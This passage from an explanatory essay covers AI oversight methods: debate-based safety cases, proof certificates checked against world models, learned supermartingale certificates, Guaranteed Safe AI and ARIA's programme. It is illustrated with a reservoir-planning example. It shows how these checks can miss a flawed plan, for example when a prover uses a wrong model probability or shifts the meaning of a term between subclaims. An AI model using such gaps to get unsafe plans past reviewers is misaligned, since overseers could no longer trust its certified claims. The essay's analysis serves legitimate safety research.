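*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses prover-estimator debate in a possible argument that an AI research agent is safe to deploy inside a company. It compares the protocol with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each path. Running that procedure would be wholly impractical, but debate is supposed to give nearly the same results, so the safety case must assume that small changes in probabilities would not alter the procedure's answers. The sketch leaves the space for evidence supporting this stability assumption blank.

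According to the sketch, which predates the correction, the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. If a large share of the important questions were unstable, the system would be safe but not very useful. For the reservoir, no answer would have the same effect as rejecting the plan.

A low average error rate may also be too weak a guarantee for such a decision. The sketch's argument covers only work where a few mistakes can't do much damage, and it relies on continued training during deployment to keep errors from building up. A planner that is right about 99 plans in 100 could still be wrong about the reservoir, and retraining it after a flood would not undo the harm to people in the valley.

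Another problem for plans is that the reviewer in the sketch judges only the claim at the end of the path, so Alice might use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. She could define an extreme storm by its inflow when she estimates the damage and by its rainfall when she estimates the probability. A storm with moderate rain on saturated ground would then count towards neither the damage nor the probability, and the reviewer could check either subclaim without noticing. Cross-examination can catch such shifts, but prover-estimator debate does not include it, and the sketch leaves combining the two to future protocols.

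## Proof certificates for policies on a stated world model

In every debate about the reservoir, a second AI system has had to challenge Alice's claims. For some claims about probability, Alice can instead supply a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple program confirm a bound on the plan's chance of failure. The program uses a world model, which explicitly describes the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them.

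### One number for each state

The certificate gives every state s a number V(s), which is never below 0. Write t(s, s′) again for the probability that the plan leads from s to s′ in one step. The program checks two conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 1 in every failure state;
- V(s) ≥ Σ t(s, s′) × V(s′) in every other state, where the sum covers every possible next state s′.

If both conditions hold everywhere, the probability of ever reaching failure from the starting state is at most the value of V there. For example, suppose V starts at 0.2 and the plan is followed many times, with each run stopping if it fails. The second condition keeps the average of V across all runs, including stopped ones, from rising above 0.2. V is at least 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in the others, so the average would exceed 0.2 if more than 20% of runs failed.

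Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use this condition for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state depends on the current state, the chosen action and chance. In one of their examples, an action taken in state s leads with equal probability to a state with value 0, back to s, or to the target, which has value 1. If the target is a failure, Alice can certify a failure probability of 1/2 with V(s) = 1/2, because

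1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2.

The system may return to s any number of times, but this one line covers all those runs. If Alice claimed V(s) = 0.4, the left side would be about 0.467 and the program would reject her certificate.

The probability of failure is still a sum over everything that might happen, but the certificate replaces that sum with many small inequalities, all of which must hold. This makes it a conjunction, like the spillway argument. If Alice's bound is too low, at least one check fails.

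### Ten seasons, ten checks

Suppose the operators follow the proposed rule for ten seasons. Alice's model gives each season a 1% chance of an extreme storm, independently of the others, and counts any flood in the valley as failure. Let V(n) be the value with n seasons left and no flood so far. At the end of the ten seasons V is 0, and after a flood it is 1. Alice sets

V(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ,

and for each n from 1 to 10 the program checks that

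V(n) ≥ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × V(n − 1).

The two sides are equal every time, so all ten checks pass. They certify a failure probability of at most V(10) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Now suppose Bob is right and extreme storms really have a probability of 3%.

| Seasons left | V in Alice's certificate | True probability of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
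| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% |

The chance of a flood is nearly three times what Alice certified, yet every check still passes, because the program takes the 1% from her model. If the model had used 3%, the first check would have failed, since 0.03 is more than V(1) = 0.01. The program cannot check which figure is right. It has confirmed only that the risk over ten seasons is at most 9.6% if extreme storms have a probability of 1%, as the model assumes.

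A similar certificate can bound the expected loss. Chatterjee and colleagues add the loss in the current state to the expected value of the next state. If the losses in the original table apply every season, Alice can set the value with n seasons left to 10.9 × n. Each check then confirms that one more season adds 10.9. Her expected loss over ten seasons is 109, compared with 150 under the existing rule. If Bob's probabilities are correct, her expected loss would actually be 307.

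### Who checks the program

A reviewer could evaluate the plan directly with a model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that model checkers are complex and can contain bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding errors and faults in other people's code. With a certificate, the reviewer can rely on a much simpler program that checks it. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a system for computer-checked mathematics, that the bound in a valid certificate holds, and they generated a checker from that proof. They also modified the model checker Storm to produce certificates, and checking these exposed bugs in their modifications.

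Rounding can make a certificate fail its check. If Alice rounds every V in the ten-season certificate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, the value with four seasons left is 3.9%. The program calculates 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.030 = 3.97%, which is larger, and rejects the certificate even though the final 9.6% is correct to one decimal place. A failed check therefore shows that the certificate is invalid, but not that its bound is false. Chatterjee and colleagues check their certificates with exact fractions. Alice could also use V(n) = n × 1%, which passes every check and certifies a slightly weaker bound of 10%.

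Proving that a plan will probably succeed takes more than proving that it will probably not fail. Suppose a crew promises each day to repair the gates tomorrow, and Alice claims that the repair is certain to happen eventually. She gives every day the value 1. A local check only requires each day's value to be no higher than the next day's, so her claim passes even though the gates are never repaired. To rule this out, Chatterjee and colleagues also require a ranking function, which gives each state a number that bounds its distance from the goal. Alice's claim fails this requirement because the crew always postpones the repair, so no finite bound exists.

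A certificate can also be too large to write out. A plan with 1,048,576 states needs a value of V for each one, which a computer can handle, but nobody could list a value for each of the 2^600 combinations in Pollock's game with the blocks. Alice would have to give a formula for V, and someone would have to show that the inequality holds everywhere. Debate could help, because Bob needs to name only one state where the inequality fails, and arithmetic can then settle whether he is right, provided both sides accept the model. But Alice may not find a short formula. Deciding whether a loop-free plan meets a failure limit is PP-complete, and certificates do not remove that difficulty.

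### Certificates for learned policies

A reservoir's water level can take any value in a range, so the model has infinitely many states. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) handles such systems by training a neural network to compute V. The method can train the policy at the same time or certify an existing one.

They call V a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, as in a casino game where a player's money tends to shrink. To certify that a system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p, their V must meet four conditions:

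- it is never below 0;
- it is at most 1 in every starting state;
- it is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state;
- outside the target, it falls on average by at least some fixed amount ε at each step, as long as it is no higher than 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, V starts at no more than 1 and must rise to 10 before the system can become unsafe. The probability of this is at most 1/10, by a standard result about supermartingales. Dividing every value by 10 gives the same scale as in the reservoir certificate, with failure at 1 and a start of at most 0.1. The fixed decrease of ε serves the same purpose as the ranking function, because it prevents the system from drifting forever without reaching its target.

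A program cannot check infinitely many states one at a time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) addresses this for systems that change continuously. It uses interval-bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs. If the limits satisfy the conditions, so does every state in the region.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that existing controllers, especially those based on deep networks, often fail to achieve a high enough probability of success to be certified. Developers then retrain the controller and try again, without clear guidance on what to improve. Even when certification succeeds, the bound depends on the model of the random disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues specify the probability distribution of these disturbances in advance, just as Alice specifies the 1%.

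### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known proposal to supervise advanced AI in this way is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable results, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. For the reservoir, the specification might be a flood probability of at most 10% over ten seasons, and the verifier would check Alice's certificate against her model of the weather.

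Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and world models from 0 to 5. A verifier reaches level 9 if it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, as Alice's does. A world model is at level 1 if it is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and at level 3 if human experts have fully audited its causal structure. Alice could therefore have a level-9 proof about a level-1 model of storms, and the proof would not improve the model.

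They also explain how to allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the reservoir dispute, Alice's and Bob's probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.02, so a season drawn from one set can match a season drawn from the other 98% of the time. The chance of at least one mismatch in ten seasons is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%. Adding this to Alice's 9.6% gives an upper limit of 27.9%, which is above the true 26.3%. But the reviewer could calculate this limit only by knowing that Alice's probabilities might be wrong by 0.02.

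In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone could obtain models, or data about the starting conditions, good enough to prove strong guarantees about the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, whose developers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but none that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars.

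*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model. It argues that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down where people can examine them. This helps the reservoir's reviewer, who can see the 1% in Alice's model and ask where it came from, but it does not show whether 1% is right.

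The post also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more cautious policy when they differ. A monitor would soon detect gates opening too slowly or the river rising faster than expected. It would be much less useful for checking the disputed probability of extreme storms. If that probability is 3% per season, there is a 74% chance that none will come in ten seasons, so a flood may be the first clear sign of trouble.

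### From power grids to firewalls

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI based on these ideas. It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and building agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

Its plans have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that AI systems had improved so quickly that there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million from training AI systems to building verification tools, according to his successor Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*. She also considered timely international agreement on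 a gatekeeper less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that it dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will continue. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems have failed. However, the programme's main tests will now be in an area where the premises are easier to check. A firewall's code determines how it handles each message, but nothing comparable settles how often extreme storms occur. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. In the reservoir plan, they would have to audit the 1% figure.

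### Proving the bound for a range

Alice does not have to commit herself to a single probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe models that replace each exact probability with a set of possible ones, because people usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. An imaginary opponent called nature picks from the set whatever is worst for the plan. The local condition becomes

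V(s) ≥ the largest value of Σ t(s, s′) × V(s′) for any probabilities in the set.

This restores the "for all" that the one-path check needs. When a plan had to succeed in every state, Bob could refute it by naming one bad storm. Now he can refute it by naming one bad set of probabilities within the range, and Alice cannot reply that those probabilities are unlikely.

In the reservoir example, the probability of a light storm stays at 90%, and the probability of an extreme storm can be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%. Bob picks 3%. The expected loss is then 30.7, which is more than 15, so the reviewer rejects the plan. To have it accepted, Alice has to justify an upper limit on the probability of an extreme storm that is below the break-even point of about 1.41%.

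| Range for extreme storms | Worst expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1.2% | 12.9 | Accept |
| 0.5% to 1.4% | 14.9 | Accept |
| 0.5% to 2% | 20.8 | Reject |
| 0.5% to 3% | 30.7 | Reject |

The program only has to check the ends of the probability range, or its corners if several probabilities vary. The worst case is always at one of these points because expected loss changes linearly as probability moves from one state to another. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a computer can verify a broad class of properties of MDPs with such ranges in polynomial time.

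The local check can reject an acceptable plan when the same unknown quantity affects the plan more than once. Suppose a two-season plan loses 10 if the first season is wet and another 10 if the second is dry. The chance of a wet season is the same in both years but is known only to lie between 30% and 70%. Whatever it is, the expected losses add up to 10. A program that checks each season separately uses the worst value for each, 70% for the first and 30% for the second, and gets a worst case of 14. If the limit were 12, it would reject the plan, even though the plan meets the limit for every possible chance of a wet season. Researchers call a set of probabilities rectangular if the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), among other works, assumes this.

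### What a wide range costs

A wide range protects the reviewer from a wrong estimate, but it also makes the reviewer reject some good plans. If the true probability of extreme storms is 1%, the proposed rule saves 4.1 units a season, which a reviewer who insists on the range from 0.5% to 3% gives up. At 0.5%, the lost saving is 9.05 units. At 3%, however, the proposed rule does worse than the existing one by 15.7 units, so caution may still be reasonable.

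A narrow range needs evidence. If the records show no extreme storms, they would have to cover about 210 independent seasons before the reviewer could put the probability below 1.41% with 95% confidence. Even if the true probability is 1%, a record that long has only about a one in eight chance of containing no extreme storm. At 95% confidence, the range could still miss the true probability, and then the proof would establish nothing about the real valley. A range for the listed storms also does not account for a landslide that is missing from the table.

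*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact if it soundly overapproximates the world, meaning it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. A commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build such models without making them too broad to prove anything useful. In another comment, someone asked how anyone would produce such a model for human psychology.

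The reservoir example shows why human behaviour is hard to account for in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model specify a set of possible human behaviours and the verifier check every one. If the set allows operators to misread any extreme storm, each such storm causes a loss of 5,000, as in the earlier example. The expected loss is then at least 0.9 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 50.9, and the plan fails even with Alice's probabilities. To lower this figure, she has to exclude some mistakes from the set and explain why the operators will not make them.

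Alice may do better by changing the plan. The same post describes a design in which a verifier proves only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety over the next few steps, rather than that an advanced controller will always stay safe. For the reservoir, the operators could keep the water just low enough that they can empty the danger zone within the warning time a forecast gives them.

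Suppose this costs 3 units in a light storm, 13 in a heavy one and 15 in an extreme storm with enough warning, while an extreme storm without enough warning still costs 1,000. If the warning comes in time for nine extreme storms out of ten, the expected loss with Bob's probabilities is

0.90 × 3 + 0.07 × 13 + 0.03 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 7.0.

The revised plan passes at every value from 0.5% to 3%. At 3%, it would still be better than the existing rule if the warning came in time for only about two in three extreme storms. Alice has to defend that claim about warnings, which the reviewer can test on past storms in many valleys, but she no longer has to settle whether extreme storms come once in 100 seasons or once in 33.
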